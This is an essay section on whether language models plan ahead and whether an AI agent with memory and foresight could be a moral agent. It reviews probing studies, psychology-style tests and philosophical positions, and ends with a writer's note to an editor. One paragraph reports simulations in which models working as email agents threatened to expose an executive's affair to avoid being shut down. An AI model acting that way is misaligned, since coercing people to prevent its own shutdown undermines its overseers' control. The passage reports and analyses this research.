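Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to predict a model's later output with a probe doesn't show that the model is planning. A probe could predict the distant output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. They say a model plans only if a representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that suit it.

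Their simplest test asks a model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model needs to have "accountant" ready to write "an" rather than "a". They tested five Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". When the researchers switched off the features for words like "accountant", the models became less likely to write "an". When they strengthened these features in cases where a model had failed, it became more likely to write "an". This is good causal evidence of planning, though only one word ahead.

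Rhyme requires planning over a longer distance. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line about grabbing a carrot, represented "rabbit" before writing a second line that ended with that word. When they changed that representation, the model changed both the final word and the words that led up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in the Qwen models. They collected the first lines of 985 couplets, and the largest model in their main study produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. When they altered its internal activity at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme, it switched in about 40% of cases. But the words before the rhyme didn't suit the new ending any better than the original words did. The model kept track of the required sound, mostly without preparing for a particular word.

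Models of similar size also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes an internal feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after a couplet's first line, when there is a rhyme to plan, but not after the second line. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at the line break. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), other work finds that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters keep the information about the rhyme at the last word of the line. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that in a task of generating random items, information about later tokens dropped sharply with distance.

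How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models and measured how closely their activity before answering was related to their activity as they produced each later token. The relation fell to about a fifth of its initial strength within ten tokens in texts from an artificial grammar, but lasted much longer in a path-finding task. On the shorter paths, the models' activity before answering was more closely related to the second intermediate stop than to the first, as if they had worked backwards from the goal.

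Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and a decoy. When a model gave one correct path, its earlier activity also contained information about the other. A model with standard training held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on longer paths. This is some evidence that the models represented more than one possible answer, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't test whether the unused path influenced the choice.

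All these models are small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size, so the largest models may plan much further ahead. But a model could prepare a rhyme with "rabbit" several words in advance without representing any future event, such as what will happen to Marco on Saturday.

### Looking for the option the model rejects

A program that takes the left-hand road at a junction may have compared both roads or may only have followed a habit. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looked for signs that a language model represents the road it doesn't take. The preprint separates three claims: that the model holds information about a possible future, that it gets this information by working through that future, and that the information influences its choice. The experiments tested only the first claim.

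Each problem described a network of arbitrarily named places, the connections between them, and the rewards at the ends. The model had to answer A or B, and each letter led down a separate branch. Three models did little better than chance on easy versions. A fourth, Gemma-4-31B, solved all 60 two-step problems and 48 of 60 four-step problems, so Sion used it for the main study.

Sion recorded Gemma's internal activity just before it answered, then used a probe to predict which of six places was the second stop on the rejected branch. Each problem had two versions with the same best choice but different rejected branches, and the probe succeeded only if it was right about both. Random guessing would succeed about once in 36 tries.

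The controls mattered more than the probe. In the original design, the probe had to find the end of the rejected branch, but in all 300 pilot problems this was the place with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A decoder could find it by reading one number, so Sion changed the target. Sion also built a comparison decoder that had no access to Gemma's internal activity and used only seven features of the text and Gemma's answer.

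In the main test, with the method fixed in advance, the probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs and the simple text decoder on 19.5%. The probe's failure is weak evidence about Gemma, because the probe also couldn't reliably identify places that the prompt named outright. A better probe later got about 69% of pairs right on development data. But there were only two possible second stops, one on each branch, and a decoder that worked out the chosen one and then picked the other did better than the probe in a direct comparison, by 82% to 69%.

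Sion therefore redesigned the problems so that elimination wouldn't work. The rejected branch now forked, with one path leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and each problem had a twin in which these were swapped, so guessing would be right half the time. The probe passed two checks on the branch Gemma had chosen, identifying the first place out of twelve candidates in 88.6% of cases and how the branch continued in 75.6%. For the rejected branch, it was right in 52.1% of cases, which was not significantly better than guessing.

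When the rules that differed between the twins came earlier in the prompt, the probe reached 70.3% on the rejected branch. But the probe compared Gemma's state before answering with Gemma's representations of the candidate places, which could then already contain information about the difference. The result suggests that the state and the representations together carry some information about the rejected branch, but it doesn't show that Gemma worked through that branch when it chose.

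Sion treats these last results as exploratory. Sion didn't run a planned follow-up because it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting the probe's advantage if the true advantage were two percentage points. The study covers one model, one kind of puzzle and one kind of probe, and it leaves out the problems Gemma got wrong. Gemma might represent the rejected branch in a form the probe can't read. It might also choose correctly without following that branch, by finding the largest reward and tracing it back to A or B.

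That may help explain the contrast with the path-finding models. The alternatives those models represented were correct answers, and the models were trained on such problems. Gemma's rejected branch was the worse option, so keeping track of its details was less useful. A program could likewise decide to keep its promise to Marco without representing what would have happened if it had broken the promise.

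### Tests borrowed from psychology

Animal psychologists have a good way to tell a habit from a choice based on consequences. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill after they ate that food somewhere else. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less, although pressing had never made them ill. Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing, apparently out of a habit that no longer depended on whether they wanted the food.

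Ida Momennejad and colleagues used related tests on language models in 2023. They described rooms, connections and rewards in words, then changed some of these details. The models, which included GPT-4, often invented connections between rooms or got stuck in loops. Those models are now old, but the method is still useful. The Animal-AI environment, which turns experiments on animals into tasks in a simulated arena, lets researchers compare programs directly with children. In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues found that learning programs did about as well as children aged six to ten at simple navigation, but the children did better when they had to take a detour or keep track of a hidden object.

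Some tests of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, involve something closer to keeping a promise. *Beyond Prompts* (2024) describes a test in which a chatbot has to recite a quotation after a set number of messages. The chatbots often recited it one message too early or too late. In another test, where a particular phrase should have triggered a response, most failures were of memory rather than foresight, because the instruction had dropped out of the model's context window.

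Language models have probably read about many published tests, so they may answer correctly because they recognise the story. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023) compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten on tests of understanding other minds. Changing the wording lowered even the best models' scores on some tests, but made almost no difference on one involving non-literal language. Tests of foresight need similar checks.

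A fair spoon test for a language-model agent would need an unfamiliar story. While working on one project, the agent might find that it can't open an unusual kind of file. After some hours of unrelated work, it would choose one tool to take, without any reminder of the file. The choices should include a tool that had earned it a reward before but would be useless now, because four-year-olds sometimes mistakenly choose such an item.

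### Why finishing a long task is not enough

Language-model agents can now work for hours on a programming project, but this doesn't show that they look far ahead. An agent can make progress without picturing the finished program by running the tests, fixing the error they report and running them again. It may also follow a sequence that it learned from thousands of human projects. A model that backs up a database before changing it may have foreseen that the data could be lost, or it may only be doing what people in its training texts usually do.

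To tell simulation from its rivals, an experimenter has to create a situation in which they lead to different behaviour.

| Simpler explanation | Control | What a system that simulates should do |
|---|---|---|
| A learned habit | Change a distant consequence and mention this once before the system acts | Change its choice at the first opportunity |
| Stored predictions of where actions lead | Keep the rewards the same but change which step leads where | Work out the new route without more training |
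| Imitation of human text | Invent rules under which the usual human advice gives bad results | Follow the new rules |
| Correcting mistakes one at a time | Make an early step irreversible and give no feedback until the end | Prepare before taking that step |
| A forecast that plays no part in the choice | Alter the forecast, in the written reasoning or the internal activity | Change its choice to match |

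The control for stored predictions is easy to overlook. The successor representation, which Sion calls an "instructive intermediate" between a habit and a full simulation, stores how often each situation is likely to follow from the present one. A program that uses it can adjust at once if Marco's favour becomes worth less. But if keeping the promise no longer leads to a favour, the stored predictions are wrong, and the program has to learn new ones.

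Passing all these tests would be strong evidence that a system weighs its options by simulating them. The system still might not imagine the future as its own, since a planner like MuZero could pass some of the tests in a board game.

### When a model describes its own future

A language model's answers about its own future are hard to interpret. *Existential Indifference* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, 100 times each, to imagine their existence a year later, including their hopes and goals. Sonnet used more future-oriented language than it had when simply describing itself. Opus used less, and the future it described included no longer running. Opus expressed no distress about this and didn't talk about preserving itself.

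These scores measure wording. A language model can copy hopes and calm farewells from human writing as easily as it can copy childhood memories, and it can also draw on what people have written about old AI models being replaced. Opus may have made a realistic prediction about models of its kind, but it could make the same prediction about another company's model.

A more informative test would be whether such a forecast affects what a model does. Experimenters could tell an agent in the middle of a long project that another model will replace it on Friday, and see whether it writes handover notes unprompted. They could tell a second agent that a different model will be replaced on Friday. If only the first agent wrote notes, it would be distinguishing its own future from another model's and preparing for its own. Even that would require only factual knowledge of its future, which K.C. could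 also have about his.

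## Whether a machine that remembers and foresees would be a moral agent

Suppose a language-model agent passes every test of memory and foresight in the last two sections. It keeps a dated record of what it did, retrieves the right entry when it matters, and predicts the outcome of each option before it chooses. Ines uses it to run her affairs, and last month it promised Marco, on her behalf, to find a babysitter for the 14th. It can retrieve this promise and predict what will happen to Marco if no babysitter comes, but moral agency may require more.

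### What "keep your promises" means

To follow a moral rule, a machine must first interpret it. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in 2018 that there are three ways to give a machine an interpretation, and that each goes wrong. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2022), he applies this trilemma to a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants AI to satisfy people's preferences about their future lives but to ignore any preference for the suffering of others. Such a machine would have to interpret "suffering".

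1. Engineers can fix a strict definition, for example that people suffer when they scream or weep. A machine with this definition might stop parents from sending a misbehaving child to her room. It might also have tried to stop the Allies from landing in Normandy.
2. They can allow the machine some freedom to interpret the word, but then they have to decide how much. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer that mustn't let human beings come to harm concludes that it should enslave them for their own good.
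3. They can let the machine learn the meaning from what people do. Human history contains genocide as well as resistance to genocide, so it is hard to predict what the machine will learn.

Ines's agent faces the same problem with "keep your promises". An agent that applied the rule rigidly would send the babysitter even after Marco's exam had been cancelled. One that interpreted it loosely might decide that emailing him a list of babysitters was enough. One that learned from human behaviour might learn that people often drop a promise when something better comes up.

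Language models have weakened the third part of the trilemma, because they learned from human writing and usually interpret ordinary moral words much as people do. But Arvan worries about reliability, and a machine that has interpreted a word sensibly many times can still do something terrible the next time.

His solution is a machine that simulates possible pasts and futures and uses the simulations to settle with other people what moral terms mean. Before sending the list, for instance, Ines's agent might predict that Marco would feel let down, and ask him what he was expecting. This would probably lead to better decisions, but the agent may not need mental time travel to do it, since the Ines who can't relive her past could also ring Marco and ask.

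It is also unclear whether an agent that did this would be a moral agent. Arvan quotes an encyclopedia entry that distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of the term. In the weak sense, a moral agent only has to be able to conform to moral requirements, even if it does so from fear of punishment. In the strong, Kantian sense, it must be able to act for the sake of the moral law. An agent that consults Marco because complaints lower its score could be a moral agent in the weak sense, but consulting him doesn't show that it is one in the strong sense.

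In the 2022 paper, Arvan leaves open which machines are moral agents. He thinks machines with a human-like moral psychology would probably be conscious and have interests, and so should have rights and freedoms similar to ours. People would then have to work out how much control humans and machines may exert over each other, a problem he calls the new control problem. If he is right, a company that only wants better decisions has a reason not to build such a machine.

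### Whether the past is its own

After her bicycle accident, Ines couldn't remember promising to look after Marco's children, but nobody doubted that she had promised, because she was the same living human being. Nothing makes a language-model agent the same agent over time so clearly, because it consists of a model, a memory store and some instructions, and its operator can change any of them separately.

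For example, the company that runs Ines's agent might replace the model overnight and keep the store, so that a different model reads "I promised Marco a babysitter" in the morning. Or the company might erase the store but keep the model, which is also working for thousands of other people and has made other promises to them. The philosopher David Chalmers asked in a 2025 paper what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. He considered several candidates, including the model itself and the copy running on particular hardware, and favoured something closer to the continuing thread of a conversation, which can move between machines. On that view, the agent that made the promise may exist only as long as the thread does.

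Operators can also edit the record, so an entry about a promise doesn't prove that the agent made one. If ten agents write to one store, the word "I" in an entry doesn't show which of them made the promise. A chatbot that starts each conversation with no record of the last one can't recall what it said yesterday when somebody complains about it.

Better records would solve some of these problems. A log that the agent can't alter could show which model did what, with which memory store and on whose instructions. It would be more reliable than most human memories, but it would still give the agent only the kind of knowledge Ines gets from her diary. That might be enough if responsibility requires only that an act be the agent's own and that the agent can find this out. But a log can't supply the feeling of having done the act, which a moral agent may also need, as Gerrans and Kennett think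 people do.

### A promise, two copies and one record

Suppose the company copies Ines's agent on the 5th so that two copies can share its work. Copy A keeps the record of the promise to Marco, but a fault erases it from copy B's store. On the 14th, no babysitter comes.

Marco accepted one promise, so he was owed one babysitter. He had no say in the copying, and it can't have cancelled that obligation. Otherwise, anyone who could be copied could easily escape their obligations. Ines is bound in any case, because the agent promised with her authority.

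The copies can be bound by the promise only if they are moral agents. If they are, Locke's view suggests that only A is bound, since B is not conscious of having promised. But then an agent could escape any promise by erasing its record of making it, and the human Ines would no longer have been bound by hers after she fell off her bicycle.

Perhaps the promise binds both copies. They can't both be identical to the agent that made it, because they are not identical to each other. But both came from that agent in the same way, and only the record distinguishes them. We could treat them like business partners who owe a single debt. Either can pay it, and once one has, the other owes nothing. This also protects Marco if the company switches A off on the 10th, because B has to find a babysitter once somebody tells it about the promise.

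A copy can be bound by a promise without being to blame for breaking it. B didn't know about the promise and had no reason to suspect anything was missing, so it has a good excuse. A has a much worse one, unless it reasonably believed that B was dealing with the matter. If B had erased the record itself to get out of the work, it would be to blame for that. Each copy is also separately answerable for what it does after the 5th. If A lies to Marco on the 12th, B hasn't lied to anyone, though it may well have the same tendency to lie, which would give the company a reason to correct both.

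Alternatively, the promise might bind whichever system is acting as Ines's assistant. A new manager takes over her predecessor's commitments to customers in this way, without remembering them or being the same person. This suits Marco, who doesn't care which copy makes the booking. But the promise then depends on the job Ines gave the system rather than on the system's past. The arrangement would also work just as well if neither copy were a moral agent.

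### Whether anything matters to it

Even with an unbroken record, the agent might not care what happens to Marco. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a moral agent must be sentient, meaning at least able to feel pleasure and pain. A moral zombie would behave exactly as we do, giving to charity or betraying its friends, but feel nothing. She thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform, and that neither can be moral agents.

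A zombie might move off your foot when you say it is hurting you, but Véliz doubts that it would be responding to your reason, since it has never felt pain and doesn't know what you are complaining about. She follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. When people consider hurting somebody, they imagine the result, remember what pain is like and flinch. This is close to what Gerrans and Kennett call dynamic evaluation, except that the imagined feelings can be another person's. For a machine that feels nothing, Véliz writes, values are only "items on a list", perhaps with numerical weights.

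That describes the promise-keeping program in the last section quite well. The program gave Marco's refusal to help a value of −2, but the number did not make the refusal bad for anyone.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that a machine could have desires without feelings. Suppose a teacher wants a marker to write on the whiteboard. Wanting the marker need not feel like anything. The desire is a state that combines with her beliefs to produce action, and a machine could have states that do the same. Such a machine could want other people to be well off. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, because satisfying its desires would give it no pleasure.

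This seems right about markers, but Véliz can reply that the teacher wants the marker for the sake of something she does care about. Semler considers a version of this reply and traces the desire to the teacher's wish to share her knowledge, which also needn't come with any particular feeling. The examples are less helpful here, because the teacher is a conscious person whose feelings may be what makes knowledge seem worth sharing.

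The same difficulty affects the argument about understanding. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because they have felt some pain themselves. Semler answers that people know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although they can't imagine what its suffering is like, and that someone can understand why being a refugee matters morally without having been one. But everybody in these examples has felt something. Semler concedes this and that the possibility of moral understanding without any consciousness is partly speculative. He then asks defenders of the sentience requirement to explain what a little experience of pain adds to the knowledge that pain is bad.

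Psychopaths don't settle whether a moral agent must be conscious. Véliz cites them as intelligent people who can't appreciate morality because they lack moral emotions. Semler answers that they may be bad moral agents, or that their trouble may come from a wider failure to govern themselves rationally. K.C. and the other patients don't settle the question either, because they lost memories or emotional reactions but remained conscious.

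Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so if Véliz is right about what moral agency requires, people may be unable to tell whether a very advanced machine is a moral agent. She thinks the burden of proof is on those who say that a machine feels.

### Whether it responds to moral reasons

Some of Véliz's other arguments fit older software better than language-model agents. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that people "can only programme it one way or another". One of her examples is software that finds poor and vulnerable people for the advertisers of expensive, low-quality colleges, and can't wonder whether this is wrong and look for more ethical work. But a current language model may object or refuse when asked to write such advertisements, and Ines's agent might change its plans when Marco explains what a missed exam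 would mean for him. His explanation is just another input to the agent, as Véliz could say, but it is also an input to Ines, so Véliz's argument again has to rest on sentience.

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. The agent must notice what is morally relevant, treat it as counting for or against an action, and be able to change its decision accordingly. Suppose Aleks would injure a bystander by taking the short way home. He has to notice the bystander, see the injury as a reason to go the long way, and then go the long way. He must also be an agent who would have taken the short way if the path had been clear.

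Researchers have begun to test parts of this in language models, with mixed results. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with people on moral dilemmas. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change when the researchers reworded a question to make "no" mean the opposite choice, even though the rewording added no moral reason for the change. These models are now old, but the test would still be useful for Ines's agent.

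A model can also appear to recognize a moral reason and act against it. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers worked as email agents at a fictional company. The agent learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Many models threatened to reveal the affair, some after writing in their reasoning that this was unethical. The scenario was artificial and left the agent few options, and written reasoning doesn't always show what produced an action. If the reasoning was accurate, though, these agents had the first part of Semler's capacity and perhaps the second, but failed at the third. People fail at it too, and we usually blame them because we think they could have done better.

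Good answers to moral questions don't prove much either, because a model may only be reproducing arguments from its training. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2026 that researchers should distinguish between giving appropriate moral answers and giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases that resemble a well-known wrong but differ in what matters morally. For example, a man who donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child isn't committing incest, but a model that matches surface features might condemn him for it.

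The source of the agent's goals raises a further difficulty. On Fischer's theory of guidance control, a person isn't responsible if a neuroscientist secretly steers her brain. A company that trains a model chooses many of its goals, and could retrain it to care less about promises. People don't choose their upbringing either, but parents have much less control over the result, and children can grow up to reject what they were taught. An agent that could examine its goals and revise them for good reasons would be a better candidate for moral responsibility. It would also be harder to control, so developers have a reason not to build it.

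Semler's fourth requirement, moral understanding, includes being able to explain in one's own words why an act is wrong and apply that explanation to a similar case. Language models do this fluently. As with the other requirements, the hard part is showing that they can still do it when the case is unfamiliar or the question is worded differently.

### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoided most of these difficulties in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) by demanding much less of a moral agent. On their account, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They called this "mind-less morality", which requires no feelings, beliefs or understanding.

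Floridi and Sanders could be so generous because they separated accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source, but it is responsible only if it also had the relevant intentions. Ines's agent could be accountable for Marco's missed exam without being to blame for it. They thought people should respond to a harmful artificial agent by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

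Véliz objects that a tornado can also operate without help. This is a little unfair, since some software, unlike a tornado, adapts its rules from experience. Her better objection is that calling something a moral agent already means that people can evaluate it as responsible. Semler calls accounts like Floridi and Sanders's "highly revisionary" because they change what "moral agent" means.

The disagreement with Floridi and Sanders is therefore partly about words. They can reply that investigators need a way to describe a harm that a program caused and no single person intended. But investigators could say that the program caused the harm and needs fixing, without calling it a moral agent.

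### Whether blame would have a point

When Marco blames Ines, he wants her to see what she did, feel bad about it, make it up to him and behave differently next time. Her agent could explain what happened and write a good apology. It has no money of its own, so somebody else would have to pay for the resit. It would behave differently next time only if it stored his complaint and retrieved it at the right moment, or if the company retrained it.

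Véliz thinks punishing a robot would be only for show. Locking it in a cell takes nothing from it, because it doesn't value its freedom. Semler agrees that it makes no sense to praise a machine in order to make it happy, but thinks a machine can deserve praise if it did the right thing for the right reason. He acknowledges that philosophers who think responsibility depends on emotions such as resentment and remorse will side with Véliz.

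Others hold that people are responsible when praising and blaming them can encourage better choices. On that view, blaming an agent that learns from complaints might be useful, but less so if the company could fix the fault directly. It would also be hard to decide which copy to complain to. If Marco complains to copy B, which has no record of the promise, copy A learns nothing.

The main positions lead to different verdicts on systems in use now:

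| Position | Adaptive spam filter | Language-model agent with a dated record |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | A moral agent if its actions can do good or harm, but not responsible | The same |
| Véliz | Not a moral agent | Not a moral agent without evidence that it can feel |
| Semler | Not a moral agent | Possibly, if it can act intentionally, has moral concepts, responds to moral reasons and understands them |
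| Gerrans and Kennett's account, extended to machines | Not a moral agent | Not a full one without a sense that its past and future are its own |

Semler excludes simple chatbots and expects artificial moral agents to be a long way off. The unstable answers in the 2025 experiments support that caution. None of these positions gives a good reason to treat the agents in use now as responsible for what they do.

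### Who answers for what it does

If Ines's agent isn't a moral agent, Marco can still hold people to account. A Canadian tribunal decided a similar case in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for what the site told customers.

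Véliz fears that calling algorithms moral agents would encourage such excuses. If people blame the software, they may overlook those who designed, commissioned and were supposed to check it, and these people will have less reason to be careful. This is a good reason not to call a machine a moral agent without evidence, but it doesn't show that no machine is one. A machine's moral agency wouldn't excuse its makers either, just as an employer who tells a clerk to mislead customers is to blame even though the clerk is too.

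It can be hard to say how much blame each person deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that technology affects what people decide and how they decide it, which complicates the usual picture of one person whose action has clear consequences. In Marco's case, the company copied the agent without checking that both copies kept their records. Ines let it make a promise that mattered and never asked whether it had found anyone. The model's developer may have known that it sometimes loses track of commitments. Each could have prevented the harm at a different point, and none intended it.

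*Artificial agents* therefore concentrates on preventing harm. It describes a "control gap" between the control an agent has over events and the moral control it ought to have. People have a duty to narrow such gaps until the remaining risk is acceptable. One way is to make the machine a real moral agent. The others are human control, safety engineering and social control, which don't require anyone to settle what moral agency is. For example, the company could check every copy of Ines's agent for missing commitments, and the agent could ask Ines before it promises anything. It could also send Marco a written confirmation, so he has a record of the promise even if both copies lose theirs.

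---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I left out Arvan's six-step process and did not use S1. The researcher's note says that the paper's record page was refused as "not to be used or sought under another address" and asks for a check that I can't make. The trilemma comes from S4, and the one-sentence account of his proposal comes from your brief. If the refusal doesn't cover S1, the six steps belong in the first sub-section. The pages held no 2025–2026 papers on language-model agents. What I say about Chalmers, Cheung and colleagues, Anthropic's simulations, Haas and colleagues and the Air Canada case, and the details of Floridi and Sanders beyond what Véliz quotes, is from memory and needs checking.*
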